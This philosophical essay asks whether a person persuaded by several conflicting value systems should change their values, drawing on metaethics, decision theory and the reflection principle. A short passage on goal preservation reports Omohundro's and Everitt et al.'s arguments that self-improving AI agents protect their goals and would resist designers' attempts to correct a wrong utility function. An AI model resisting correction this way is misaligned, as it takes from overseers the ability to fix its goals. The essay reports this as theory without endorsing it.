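# Should You Change Your Values Because Other People's Value Systems Persuade You?

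## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

Moral persuasion can change what people care about as well as what they believe. Whether they should let it do so is an old question in ethics. It is also a question for metaethics, which studies what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true, and for epistemology, which studies when a belief is justified. The question becomes hard when several people each present the same listener with a developed, convincing view of how to live, and those views conflict.

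A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, calls such things intrinsic values and contrasts them with money, which people want for what it gets them. His example is honesty, which at least some people value in itself. A value system is a set of values, the priorities among them, and the reasons its holders give for them. An adherent is a person who holds a value system and can argue for it.

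The thought experiment goes as follows.

1. An agent starts with values of its own.
2. The agent draws several value systems at random from a large pool.
3. For each system, the agent spends time with an able adherent, who explains it and argues for it.
4. Several adherents persuade the agent, although their systems contradict one another.
5. The agent has to decide what to value.

These conditions rule out some easy answers. Because the draw is random, nobody has picked the speakers to steer the agent, and the agent cannot claim to have found the best ones. The adherents argue well, so the agent cannot dismiss their systems as badly defended. The systems also conflict, so the agent cannot accept everything that sounded right.

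Lucian's *Hermotimus*, a second-century dialogue translated by the Fowlers in 1905, comes close to this case. Lycinus tells Hermotimus, a student of the Stoics, that nobody can know which school of philosophy is best without trying them all. At twenty years or more each, ten schools would take over two centuries. Hermotimus also worries that a man who commits himself to the first school will never leave it to try another. Lycinus recommends doubting everything, like a juror who waits to hear the other side, but later admits that the seeker also needs trained critical judgment. Without it, he warns, the seeker is like "water spilt on a table", which anybody can lead in any direction with a finger. Even trying every school might fail, because the philosophers who have tried to define happiness may all be wrong, just as ten people guessing how many beans a man has hidden in his hand may all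 be wrong.

Lycinus never doubts that the hand holds some number of beans, but the thought experiment leaves open whether any value system could be the correct one.

### Ana and the five adherents

Suppose the agent is Ana, who cares about everyone's welfare equally. A stranger's illness matters to her as much as her brother's, and she gives a tenth of her pay to a charity that treats malaria abroad. She draws five value systems and spends a few weeks with an adherent of each.

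- A hedonist holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. The hedonist asks Ana to name a benefit that makes no difference to how anybody's life feels, and she cannot think of one she would pay for.
- An ethical egoist holds that each person ought to do whatever best serves that person's own interests. Ana has one life, and strangers have theirs to look after. This is a claim about what is right. Some philosophers defend a neighbouring claim about what is rational, which Christine Korsgaard (2000), in *The Myth of Egoism*, calls the egoistic principle: reason directs an agent to maximize the satisfaction of the agent's own desires and interests.
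- A Stoic holds that good character is the only real good. Health and comfort are worth having, but a person can live well without them. Ana starts to notice how much of her distress comes from wanting to control things she cannot.
- A defender of family and tradition holds that Ana owes most to the people and customs that formed her, and that nobody can rebuild such things once they are gone. The economist Robin Hanson described this attitude to the philosopher Agnes Callard in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast. The conservative's complaint, as Hanson put it, is "You're risking this thing we value going away."
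- The last adherent puts the relief of suffering first, and would give up a great deal of ordinary happiness to prevent one case of agony. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) contains a first-person example of such a view: a conviction of "the overwhelming importance of reducing extreme suffering", in place by the age of nineteen and little changed since.

Each of them persuades Ana for a while. This is realistic enough, since people readily take on the values of those around them, and the effect typically fades within about three days, according to earlier research that *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites. During the egoist's weeks she cancels her donation. With the Stoic she wonders why she ever thought that illness could ruin a life. By the end she has found all five convincing, but she cannot combine their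 views because they conflict. The hedonist counts pain as bad in itself, and the Stoic denies it. The egoist would have her keep the money, the defender of tradition would have her spend it on her parents, and the fifth adherent would have her send it wherever the pain is worst.

### Beliefs, means and ends

Suppose Ana reads that the drug her charity uses has stopped working in half the districts it serves, and she believes it. She has changed a factual belief. If she then moves her donation to a charity that hands out bed nets, she has changed her means, because she still wants strangers to be well but has picked another way to help them. If the defender of tradition convinces her that her parents' comfort matters more than strangers' lives, and she would hold this view whatever the facts about drugs and nets were, she has changed an end, and only this kind of change is a value change.

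Everyday choices depend on both beliefs and values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely rain seems and how much the walker minds getting wet or carrying things. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) gives an example of a change in means. Someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box wants the box at hand. On finding it empty, they lose interest in the box but like chocolates as much as before. One way to check whether a person's means or values have changed is to ask whether the change would reverse if the facts changed back. In this example it would, because the person would want the box again if it were refilled.

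Decision theorists have well-developed methods for revising beliefs and choosing means, but they usually hold the ends fixed. Ammann notes that under expected utility theory, which ranks actions by the probability-weighted value of their possible outcomes, any change in an agent's values counts as undesirable or as a failure of rationality. The Cardiff post raises a puzzle this leaves about big decisions such as adopting a child or emigrating. The right choice depends on the person's values, but those may change over time. Which values should the person use to decide?

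Value changes also differ in size. Ammann distinguishes replacing a value, adding one while keeping the rest, and refining an existing one. The hedonist asks Ana only to refine a value, since she would still count everyone equally but have a more definite view of what welfare is. The egoist asks her to replace her central value. Depending on how far she follows the defender of tradition, she might add a special concern for her family while keeping her concern for strangers, or she might replace her concern for strangers with it.

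All of this is hard to apply because people don't have a list of their goals that separates ends from means. Greenberg thinks of intrinsic values as psychological facts that one could in theory read off a person's brain, but people are often unsure of their own. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this axiological uncertainty and treats it as separate from uncertainty about the world.

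Callard's own history shows how unclear the boundary can be. In high school she bought and collected books, and sincerely valued them as physical objects. Over her college years she realized that what she liked was the ideas in them, and the books stopped mattering. One could describe this equally well as losing an end or as discovering that books had been a means all along. It is hard to see what further fact about the teenage Callard would decide between them.

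In Hanson's example, he used to value libertarianism highly and assumed that it fitted with the other things he wanted. Then he read about cultural evolution and concluded that the cultures that had thrived in history were not very libertarian. He now had to rank liberty against a culture's capacity to last, which he had never needed to do before. His new belief revealed the conflict but did not by itself determine how he should rank the two.

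New concepts can do something similar. A speaker in *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'* remarks that if people define what they want in terms of one picture of the world and then give up that picture, they have to rework their preferences too. If the hedonist convinces Ana that "welfare" lumps together several unrelated things, she will have to decide again what she wants everyone to have, even though nobody has argued against wanting welfare for everyone.

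Some would say that the deepest values never change. On that view, a man who learns to love poetry has only found a new way to get the pleasure he always wanted. Ammann objects that one can posit a deeper fixed value behind any change, so the hypothesis explains too much. Knowing that the man seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz. This objection does not prove that there are no fixed deep values, and the yellow box case plainly involves something like one. Ammann's other argument is stronger. People have limited minds and are not born with an attitude to everything. They eventually meet something new to them, and they cannot have held their attitude to it all along.

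### Persuasion, endorsement and equilibrium

Persuasion works through the listener's own judgment. The adherent offers reasons, examples and stories, and the listener accepts them. A blow to the head can change what somebody wants, but that isn't persuasion. Many people associate persuasion first with advertisers and politicians. In an interview with David McRaney on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg was surprised by an account of persuasion as something the hearer takes part in. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, and philosophers dispute its exact definition.

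Ana can find an adherent persuasive without yet having the adherent's values. On Callard's account, valuing something means being disposed to believe it is valuable, to want to engage with it, and to have feelings about it, such as loss or anger. Callard, for example, believes that square dancing is valuable but has no interest in doing it. Similarly, Ana may accept every step of the Stoic's argument and still be distraught when a friend falls ill. She would then have the Stoic's belief but her old emotions, and an observer who asked only what she believes would overestimate how much she had changed.

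Reflective endorsement is approval of one's own values, or of a change in them, after considering them and how they arose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper about how people's preferences shift as they deal with AI systems, has a formal version:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the set of preferences the person has at a later time T, and D_refl measures how much the person supports what happened, judging by those preferences. The choice of T matters a good deal. At the end of the egoist's visit, Ana approves of having cancelled her donation, but a month later she may be ashamed of it.

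Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases agree because the person has adjusted them until they do. John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Carl Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a philosopher may change a principle to fit a judgment about an example, or "bite the bullet" and give up the judgment. Ana's principle is that everyone counts equally. She also judges that she should sit with her dying father, even if two strangers would gain more from her afternoon. She can weaken the principle, abandon the judgment, or look for a reason why people who count everyone equally should still look after their own parents. In a passage Knight quotes, Rawls describes a very demanding form of the method that considers every view a person might plausibly come to hold,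 along with all the relevant philosophical arguments, so hearing from five adherents is only a small part of it.

### What Ana can do

Ana can keep her original values and treat the visits as an education without having a rebuttal to every argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalls a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they have a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching this skill would be a terrible idea. He points out that a practised arguer can easily out-argue someone with little education.

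She can adopt the last system she heard. Doing so means trusting her present conviction, but it also means that she would now be a Stoic if she had heard the Stoic last.

She can mix the value systems. She might keep counting everyone equally, give extra weight to the worst suffering, and care about her parents in a way she did not before. The result would be a new value system that none of the five adherents would recognize as their own.

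Hedging produces similar behavior, but a person who hedges has not settled what to value. She divides her confidence among the value systems and chooses actions by weighing how likely each system is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. Ana might split her donation between malaria treatment and pain relief for the dying without having decided whether suffering comes first.

She can also refuse to listen, before the first visit or after any of them. Callard observes in Minds Almost Meeting's *Fear of persuasion* that people fear being persuaded by individuals more than by their culture, though their culture is what persuades most of them. *balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, an essay from January 2024, gives reasons for and against listening. People who never consider new value systems may settle on their final values too early, which is a reason for something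 like a duty to listen. But some value systems may be traps, meaning that they are far worse than what a person would reach by reflecting well and so contagious that merely considering them is likely to lock the person in permanently. The best value systems are probably contagious too, so it is hard to tell them from the traps without considering them.

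## What a change of values could be correcting

Calling some value systems traps implies that some values are worse than others by some standard. If Ana is wrong about the malaria drug, the patients who stay ill after taking it will be evidence of her mistake. When the egoist talks her out of giving money to strangers, it is much less clear what could show whether she has corrected a mistake or made one. Theories of value disagree about this, so "should she change her values?" means something different under each of them.

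### Keeping the goals one has

David Hume thought that people can use reason to find mistakes in their beliefs and in their choice of means, but never in their ultimate ends. If he was right, no argument can correct Ana's concern for strangers, and she has a plain reason to keep it.

That reason comes from expected utility theory. Let U score outcomes by Ana's present values, and let o stand for each outcome that might follow from her choice. She compares two sums:

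EU(keep) = Σ P(o | keep) · U(o)

EU(change) = Σ P(o | change) · U(o)

U appears in both lines because it is what Ana cares about when she decides. If she keeps her values, her later self will look for actions that score well on U. If she adopts the egoist's values, her later self will look for actions that score well on something else, and these will do as well on U only by luck. Suppose her donations over the next ten years would treat 500 people, but as an egoist she would spend the money on a nicer flat. She would be pleased with the flat then, but she is deciding now, when she cares about the 500 people who would go without treatment.

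In a post on the forum LessWrong, erratio gives the standard illustration, a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave his other values alone. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self objects to, even though he would feel fine about the murders afterwards.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to machines, arguing that AI systems able to improve themselves will tend to protect their goals. In the talk based on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then actively work against its original goal.

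Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of this and found that it needs two conditions. The agent must foresee how changing itself will affect its later behaviour, and it must judge that future by the utility function it has now. In simplified notation, such an agent values an action by

Q_t = E[ u_t + γ · V_t(π_next) ]

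where u_t is its present utility function, γ discounts later rewards, and π_next is the way of choosing that the action will leave it with. The agent knows that its future conduct may change, but V_t still scores that conduct by present standards. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent which chooses optimally by this rule will make only harmless changes to itself.

Without the first condition, an agent may damage its own goals by accident. Ana would do this if she enjoyed the egoist's company without noticing that she was about to stop giving. Without the second, an agent has an incentive to want whatever is easiest to get. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that exploits a bug in its interface to give itself full marks whatever happens on the board. If Ana picked a value system by how satisfied it would leave her, she ought to start caring only about things she already has.

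The proof applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to fix it. The argument also supports keeping whichever goals someone has when they apply it. Ana could use it before the first visit to justify guarding her concern for strangers against the egoist, and at the end of the egoist's visit to justify guarding her egoism against the Stoic. She could not use it to determine which of the two was worth guarding.

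Even on its own terms, the argument has exceptions, because the comparison above assumes that Ana's values affect the world only through what she later does. That is false when other people react to her values. In a comment under erratio's post, Mestroyer describes Alex, who paints well but cares only about how much good music there is, and Beth, who composes well but cares only about good paintings. If they swap values, each gets more of what they originally wanted. They could agree to work for each other instead, but each would have to trust the other to keep doing it. People with conflicting aims can also compromise by each moving towards the other's preferences. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* notes that both lose something this way, though less than in a destructive fight. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a grimmer case, in which an agent makes itself value revenge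 even when taking it would harm the agent, and lets its enemies know so that they leave it alone.

Ana might have a reason of this kind to care more about her parents, for instance if they would otherwise stop speaking to her, but the defender of tradition would hardly count that as winning the argument.

The other exception arises when the thing someone values turns out not to exist. If a man who has spent his life trying to please a river god stops believing in the god, his utility function no longer ranks anything, because it ranked outcomes by how pleased the god would be. He might come to care about the river itself, or about the neighbours he met at the shrine. Either might fit his old values, but those values do not determine which one replaces them.

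*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* attacks the argument more directly. Rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it does not break this requirement. On this account, Ana is not irrational if her concern for strangers fades on Monday and she cancels her donation on Tuesday. That seems right for values that drift, but it fits the pill less well, because Gandhi still wants people to live while he is deciding whether to swallow it. Even if the objection succeeds, a weaker claim may survive. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their basic desires were chosen at random, and found a bias towards preserving those desires.

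A bigger problem is that people do not have explicit utility functions. A speaker in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* complains that theorists infer an agent's preferences from its choices and then use those preferences to explain the choices. For example, an observer sees Ana give to charity, infers that she values strangers, and then cites that value as the cause of her giving. But Ana also puts her dying father ahead of strangers. If she is told to keep her values, she still doesn't know which one to keep when they clash. Even Omohundro expects that a machine will have to work out its goals before it can protect them, because its designers may have left them implicit in an algorithm.

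So goal preservation helps Ana most where her values are already clear. She knows she does not want to become someone who would walk past an injured child, and she needs no theory of value to refuse a pill that would change her in that way. Goal preservation helps her much less when she has to weigh her mother's loneliness against a stranger's fever, because she may have no settled view to preserve.

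### If some values are true

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would think of them. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, discuss a strong version called Robust Realism, which the philosopher David Enoch defends. If realism is true, Ana's original values could be wrong in the same way that her belief about the drug could be.

This changes how we should think about the pill. In a reply to readers of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, its author remarks that an agent who believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to become someone who will do it. Gandhi would then have a reason to refuse that does not depend on what he wants. But realism can also be a reason to take a pill. Suppose a slave owner in 1800 were offered a pill that would make him care about the people he owns as much as he cares about his own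 children. He would free them and lose his fortune, which would be a disaster by his present values, so goal preservation would be a reason for him to refuse. A realist who thinks slavery is wrong will say that he ought to take it, and most people, realists or not, would want him to.

Enoch's argument for realism bears on how Ana should treat her disagreements with the adherents. When two friends want to do different things on a Saturday, neither preference deserves extra weight because of whose it is, so tossing a coin is fair. When two climbers disagree about whether a rope will hold, tossing a coin would be absurd. Enoch thinks that moral disputes resemble the second case. If Ana and the egoist find an injured stranger by the road, she will not think it fair to toss a coin over whether to stop. But one can accept that a coin toss would be wrong here without being a realist. Ana may refuse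 to compromise because she cares a great deal about the stranger, and people are often unwilling to leave such things to chance.

For a realist, being persuaded can be a sign of truth, and how good a sign depends on how reliable Ana is. Her being persuaded by the Stoic supports Stoicism only so far as

P(persuaded | Stoicism is true) > P(persuaded | Stoicism is false)

and the support is weak if the two numbers are close. Her own record is not encouraging. Five systems that contradict one another all persuaded her, and at most one of them can be true in full. At least four times, then, she found a whole system convincing although it contained something false. She may still have learned something true from each. The Stoic could be right that wanting to control everything makes people miserable, and wrong that health is not a real good.

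### What Ana would value under better conditions

Many philosophers want to allow for mistakes about value without moral facts of that kind, and idealizing subjectivism is one way to do so. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some idealization procedure. The procedure might involve learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, or reasoning until no contradictions remain. The "because" distinguishes this view from realism. A realist could agree that a well-informed Ana would value the right things, just as a careful astronomer would believe true things about Mars, but an idealizing subjectivist thinks the well-informed Ana's attitudes are what make those things valuable for the actual Ana.

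The view can explain several ways in which she might now be wrong.

- She treasures a family custom because she thinks it is centuries old, but her grandmother made it up in 1962.
- She thinks the Stoic's arguments moved her. In fact she wanted the Stoic to like her, and if she realized this she would lose interest in Stoicism.
- She knows the number of children who die of malaria but has never pictured one of them. A day on a hospital ward would change how she ranks their lives against a new kitchen.
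- She agrees that preventing suffering comes first until someone points out that a painless end to all life would prevent all of it.
- She prefers the hedonist's view to the Stoic's, the Stoic's to the traditionalist's, and the traditionalist's to the hedonist's. Omohundro's example of such a circle is a traveller who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, and who therefore drives round and round.
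- She enjoys it when a colleague fails, and wishes she did not.

Only the first is an ordinary factual mistake. In the others, someone has to decide which of Ana's attitudes should give way. She has a spiteful desire and a desire to be rid of it, and calling the second her ideal self's desire already assumes that the spiteful one should give way.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch doubts that subjectivists are entitled to idealize at all. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to change your watch's battery and clean its mechanism before you look, because a watch in good order is better at tracking the time, which does not depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, there would be no reason to change the battery, since, as Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading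 would be, that would be the right reading". If Ana's responses make things valuable, they are like the watch that determines the time, and it is unclear why it should matter whether she was well informed, calm or consistent when she had them. Wanting better conditions seems to presuppose an independent truth for them to help her track, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

Subjectivists could answer that idealized desires give more sensible results than actual ones. Enoch thinks this is not enough, because a theory also needs a reason for its results beyond matching the verdicts people already hold. Subjectivists could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to find. He concedes that his argument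 does not apply to subjectivists who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer their theory as a partial replacement for it. This is a large concession, because, as Sobel points out, several leading subjectivists always meant their theories this way.

Sobel's main reply is that there is an independent fact to track, which is what the option would be like rather than how valuable it is. In a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best, the testers rinse the person's mouth between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste does not spoil the first one. They want the person to react to the ice cream as it really tastes, and they can do this without knowing the winner in advance or believing that one flavour is objectively best. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. She wants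 the marriage she imagines, and in one sense she does not want the actual one. On Sobel's account, informed desires have more authority because they are desires for the option as it would actually be.

Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both sides have missed something. He argues that subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

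Sobel's reply seems good to me as far as taste and marriage go, though its reach is limited.

It covers cases where Ana does not know what something would be like, such as a day on the malaria ward or a life without her family's company. But the adherents mostly disagree about whether her mother should count for more than a stranger, and Ana could know exactly how her mother's loneliness and a stranger's fever feel without knowing the answer. Sobel confines his argument to what is good for the person who has the desires, although he believes it extends to reasons for action in general.

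Subjectivists also have to choose a procedure. Ana might become a hedonist if she read everything relevant in one order, and a Stoic if she read it in another. No independent fact about value determines which order is right, and the resulting Stoic's approval of the order that produced her would do little to settle the question. Subjectivism can tolerate some of this variation. If nearly every reasonable procedure would lead Ana to reject egoism, but some would lead her to hedonism and others to Stoicism, then egoism would be a mistake for her and the choice between the other two would have no determinate answer.

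Her weeks with the adherents resemble an idealization procedure in some respects. She learned facts, pictured lives she had never considered, and heard objections, but she was also tired, flattered or lonely at times. Her conviction is evidence about what she would value under better conditions only to the extent that it came from the information and arguments.

### What follows from what she already values

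Constructivists agree that nothing is valuable independently of people who value things, but they look for the answer in a person's present commitments. Sharon Street, in *What Is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), holds that a claim about value is true when it follows from within the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who takes some things to be reasons. For example, if Ana knows that the noon train is the only way to reach her father today but sees no reason whatever to catch it, she does not really think that she must see him today. Valuing something brings commitments that a person can fail to notice.

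Ana gave in to the hedonist because she could not think of a worthwhile benefit that nobody would feel. If hedonism follows from what she values, accepting it corrects an oversight. But suppose she has a friend whose husband is secretly unfaithful, and she thinks this is bad for the friend even if the friend never finds out and stays happy. Then hedonism does not follow from Ana's values, and the hedonist persuaded her only because she did not think of this friend.

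Constructivists disagree about how much follows from the mere fact that someone values something. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argues that morality does. People act as parents, friends or citizens, and these identities give them reasons. These identities depend on a more basic one, that of a human being who needs reasons to act, which nobody can give up while still acting for reasons. Anyone who takes their own reasons seriously must therefore value their own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are shareable by nature, so a person who values their own humanity must value other people's too. If this works, egoists are making a mistake by their own standards, and so was Ana when she cancelled her donation. Critics have often attacked the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, since it seems possible to value one's own humanity because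 it is one's own.

Street thinks that much less follows. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on the values that person starts with. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people for fun and had no other value that conflicted with this, would have reason to torture them. Many people will think this shows the theory is false. Street replies that such a person would be very unlike any actual human being, and that our intuitions about him are a poor guide.

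On Street's view, Ana's case has a further complication, because her standpoint changes. If the defender of tradition showed her that special concern for her parents follows from things she already valued, she has learned something. If his stories instead gave her a new basic concern, that concern did not follow from her old standpoint. But it is part of her new one, so caring for her parents now follows from what she values. Street's theory therefore counts against caring for them before the change, or at least does not support it, and supports it afterwards. To say whether the change was an improvement, Ana has to choose which standpoint to judge it from.

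### When nothing settles the matter

Perhaps at some point no fact about the world, or about Ana, determines what she should value. Jean-Paul Sartre described such a case in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a 1945 lecture. One of his students had lost a brother in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to go to England and join the Free French, but his mother lived only for him and would have despaired if he left. Sartre considered which principles might guide him. The Christian command to love his neighbour didn't specify which neighbour. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means seemed to rule out both choices. The student hoped to trust his feelings, but staying was the only way to show that he loved his mother enough to stay. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose".

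Sartre adds that people who ask for advice have usually chosen already, because they know roughly what their adviser will say. The random draw partly protects Ana from this, since she did not pick the Stoic in order to hear Stoicism. But she still has to decide how much authority to give each adherent once she has heard them all. Even if she learned that full information would turn her into an egoist, she could ask whether to follow that better-informed self or be appalled by it.

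One worry is that such a choice is arbitrary. If Ana cannot get it wrong, she might as well toss a coin between the egoist and the Stoic. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang gives the will a more limited role. Two options can be on a par, so that neither is better but they are not equally good, since a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. Chang argues that a person can then commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. Ana could make herself someone who puts her parents first, but she could not make it true that the malaria drug works or give herself a good reason to become cruel, because commitment has this power only when her other reasons do not settle the choice. Philosophers disagree about how often that happens. A realist will say that in many of the cases where Chang or Sartre would have Ana choose, she merely doesn't know which option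 is better.

Ana does not know which of these theories is right, but a change of values based on a false factual belief is suspect under all of them. Beyond that, the theories differ on how her conviction matters.

| View | What a change of values could correct | What being persuaded can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | Nothing about her ends, only her beliefs and means | That she has misjudged a fact or a means, or that someone has altered her goals |
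| Moral realism | False beliefs about what is valuable, and concerns that do not fit the truth | That the new values may be true, if she is more easily persuaded of truths than of falsehoods |
| Idealizing subjectivism | A gap between what she values now and what she would value under better conditions | What she would value under those conditions, if information and argument did the persuading |
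| Constructivism | A failure to see what her own commitments imply | That a value follows from her commitments, if the argument relied on them and left none out |
| Self-creation | Factual mistakes and self-deception, but not the final choice | That a way of life is open to her and attracts her, which leaves her to decide whether to commit to it |

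## Whether to listen when one can foresee being changed

Ana could have turned all five adherents away before the first visit, and that might have been sensible if she had known what the visits would do to her. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a simpler version of this choice. An altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn them into an egoist, as it regularly does to its readers. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Before reading it, the altruist may think of it as brainwashing, but anyone who had read it would think it had shown them a more compelling way to live.

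Suppose Ana finds this novel on a friend's shelf. She could read it, leave it there, or reason that since reading it would make her an egoist anyway, she may as well become one now.

Ana has to base her forecast on other people. She could use readers who once shared her views, much as doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from what happened to people in similar health. If 160 of 200 readers who gave a tenth of their pay to charity before reading the novel were egoists when they finished it, that suggests an 80% chance that she would convert. But people who choose to read an egoist novel may already be tired of giving, so a book club that assigned it to everyone would be a better sample. She would also want to know how many of the 160 were still egoists a year later, since the values people absorb from those around them often fade within days.

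By her present values, Ana clearly should not read the novel. Suppose it would also sharpen her judgment about charities, so that if she stayed an altruist, her donations over ten years would treat 625 people instead of 500. With a 20% chance of staying an altruist, she can expect to treat 0.2 × 625 = 125 people if she reads it, against 500 if she does not. Reading would raise the expected number only if the chance of conversion were below 20%. This is goal preservation again, however, and if egoism is correct, the number of people treated is the wrong thing to count.

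### Believing now what one expects to believe later

The argument for becoming an egoist now relies on the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Here A is a claim, P_now is a person's present credence (their degree of confidence, from 0 to 1), and P_later is their credence at a later time. Someone who learns tonight that tomorrow morning they will be 70% confident of rain should be 70% confident of it now. Someone unsure what they will think should take the average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is.

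Let A be the claim that egoism is correct. Ana's credence in it is 0.1, and she has decided to read the novel. She expects to finish with a credence of 0.9 if it converts her and 0.1 if it does not. By the reflection principle, her credence today should be

P_now(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

before she has read a page.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, shows why someone would accept this with the example of a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%. By his own procedures, he will lower that figure to below 20% by morning, whatever data arrive overnight. His evening forecast is defective because he could already have lowered it. If reading the novel is like receiving the overnight data, Ana's credence of 0.1 has the same defect.

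The principle does not help Ana decide whether to read the novel. If she decides against it, she expects to still think that egoism is probably wrong, and the same formula lets her keep her credence of 0.1. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, notes the same limit in a parallel principle about desires, which applies only after a person has made the choice. The reason readers convert matters in either case. If they convert because the novel contains good arguments for egoism, their conversion is evidence that such arguments exist, and Ana has that evidence even if she never reads the book.

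### When a later opinion is a poor guide

The standard counterexample to the reflection principle comes from David Christensen. In it, someone is certain that they will take LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. By the reflection principle, this person should already be 99% confident that they can fly. But the fact that they will take LSQ is no evidence that they can. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses this case along with five other kinds of exception.

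Two of the other exceptions are closer to Ana's case. In one, a person is 90% sure that their friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed. Persi is so eloquent that he will leave them certain he knows. If he tells the truth when he knows and guesses when he does not, then on hearing him announce heads they should have a credence of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 in heads. Because they will instead be certain, they have reason to discount that later certainty slightly, but not to ignore it. The other case is a university where every professor is a voluntarist about belief, roughly someone who thinks people may choose what to believe. An agnostic who expects to become a theist there because the university will change their standards should not treat their enrolment as evidence that God exists.

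The novel could work in any of these ways. It is a little like LSQ if it wins readers over by making selfish characters charming, and more like the university if it trains them to dismiss any reason that isn't about themselves.

Briggs concludes that people must obey the principle only if they are certain they will learn truths and respond to them properly. The proper response is to conditionalize, which means setting one's new credence in a claim to one's old credence in it given what one has learned. Someone nearly certain of doing this should come close to obeying the principle.

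Van Fraassen would rather keep the principle and argue that the counterexamples fall outside it. He would not count what people say in their sleep or under hypnosis as their own opinion. He thinks people who do keep control of their minds should take responsibility for how their opinions will change. He imagines a scientist who rejects materialism, and whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in it. The scientist's own diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should resolve to change views only for good reasons. Ana could make the same resolution before she opens the novel. It might help, although most of the 160 converts presumably didn't plan to get carried away by a novel.

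Maher (1992) argues in *Diachronic Rationality* that violating the reflection principle need not be irrational, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of credence that violates it. A person who expects somebody to slip them LSQ need not believe that they can fly, but they should not take the drug voluntarily. By the same reasoning, if Ana thinks the novel works like a drug, she should keep her present view and not read the book.

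Ana should therefore move towards egoism in advance only to the extent that she thinks true information and sound argument converted the other readers. Even then, she would only be raising her credence in egoism, which is not the same as living as an egoist.

### From beliefs to values

All this assumes that egoism is a claim that might be true. Spohn (2023) states the reflection principle only for empirical propositions, and the claim that egoism is correct does not seem to be one. If there are no moral truths, Ana needs a version of the principle for values themselves.

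Van Fraassen gives the example of a boy, Pierino, who treats one block as worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will treat one marble as worth three blocks. A trader buys three of his marbles for one block now and sells them back next year for nine blocks. Pierino ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, though he was content with both exchanges. He can rule out such losses only if his present valuation lies within the range of valuations he thinks he might come to have.

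This argument only weakly supports a principle about values. Van Fraassen himself no longer relies on such arguments, and *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) contends that the parallel argument about beliefs and bets depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Pierino can also solve his problem more simply, by keeping his marbles because he will want them next year while still preferring to play with blocks today.

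The extension does work for desires that change only as a rational response to information, as Wolfgang Schwarz shows in a short proof. Suppose Ana knows that tomorrow she will learn one of several facts, each of which would make it rational for her to want to switch charities. For each fact, she already wants to switch if it is true, and she knows that one of them is true, so she should want to switch today. But if the novel changes what she cares about for its own sake, there may be no such fact for her to anticipate.

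Decision theorists have only recently begun to model changes of this deeper kind. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, for example, treat a person's preferences as depending on which features of the options motivate that person. On their account, the novel could convert Ana without giving her any new information. She already knows that bed nets would protect strangers and that a nicer flat would benefit her. If who benefits starts to matter to her, she will rank the flat above the nets.

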